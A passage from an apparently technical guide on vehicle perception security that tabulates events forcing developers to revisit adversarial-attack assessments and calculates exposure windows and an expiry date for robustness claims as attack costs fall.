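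Breier and Hou list three kinds of event that reopen a decision about a chip. These are a change in the architecture or the attackers considered, a new secret or security decision in the design, and a published attack on the same family of components. A list for perception could look like this:

| Event | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|
| Researchers publish an attack on a similar sensor or model | Test it on the vehicle and score it for a follower |
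| Someone releases code, a finished pattern or a kit | Replace the development cost with the price of getting it |
| Equipment becomes cheaper | Recalculate the total and compare it with every profile |
| The developer or a supplier retrains the perception model | Repeat the attack tests on the new version |
| The vehicle gets new roads, speeds or weather conditions | Add them to the scope and test under them |
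| Several vehicles miss a sign or stop needlessly at one place | Inspect the site and investigate a possible attack |
| The vehicle starts a new use, such as carrying valuable goods | Revise the adversary's goals and budget |

New attacks matter even if the vehicle hasn't changed. ISO/SAE 21434 warns that attack techniques may have evolved since a reused component was developed. It also requires companies to keep, until support ends, the configuration information needed for repairs. A perception developer should keep every model version still on the road, along with recorded drives, so that it can test a newly published adversarial patch against all those versions overnight.

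The safety claim is false until the repair reaches the cars. UN Regulation No. 155 requires mitigation "within a reasonable timeframe" but gives no number of days. If a developer needs 10 days to notice a working adversarial patch, 45 to retrain and test the model, and 30 to update nearly all the cars, the fleet is exposed for 85 days. Restricting the vehicles within two days of noticing, for example by keeping them away from unmapped junctions, would cut the exposure to 12 days. The safety case should state both periods, and the developer should rehearse the restriction.

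### Setting an expiry date

The developer can estimate when falling prices will defeat the claim. If an attack costs $C_0$ today and its price halves every $h$ years, its price after $t$ years and the time $t^*$ at which it reaches an adversary's budget $B$ are

$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h} \qquad\qquad t^* = h \log_2 \frac{C_0}{B}$$

Suppose the attack costs $10,000, the budget is $1,000 and the price halves every two years. The price must fall by a factor of ten, and $\log_2 10$ is about 3.3, so the attack becomes affordable after about 6.6 years. These figures are assumed. If the price halved every year, the attack would become affordable after about 3.3 years, and if it halved every three years, after about ten.

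The three-year renewal of the manufacturer's certificate would catch this too late. At the renewal in year six, the attack would cost $1,250, which is still above the budget, but by the next renewal in year nine it would cost about $440. The yearly report would catch it in year seven, when the attack would cost about $880, but the developer would only then be starting on a repair. If the repair needs a new sensor and takes two years, work has to begin within 4.6 years, so that would be a better expiry date.

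By the same calculation, if cars stay on the road for 15 years and the price of an attack keeps halving every two years, the attack would have to cost about $181,000 at approval to still cost more than $1,000 at the end. A developer that can't show such a margin should plan for repairs during the vehicle's life instead of claiming lifelong resistance.

The formula assumes that the whole cost falls at the same rate, but $3,000 of the laser follower's $13,000 is labour, which may not get cheaper. If only the equipment price fell, the total would never drop to $1,000.

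A ready-made kit can remove both the labour and the waiting time. If someone sold one for $500, the attack would cost $500 that day, regardless of the predicted curve. If the chance of such a kit appearing is 10% each year, the chance that none appears within 6.6 years is only about 50%. The claim should therefore expire no later than the calculated date, and immediately if a kit is published. The developer then has to apply the restriction it prepared that same day, before it knows how well the kit works on its vehicles.
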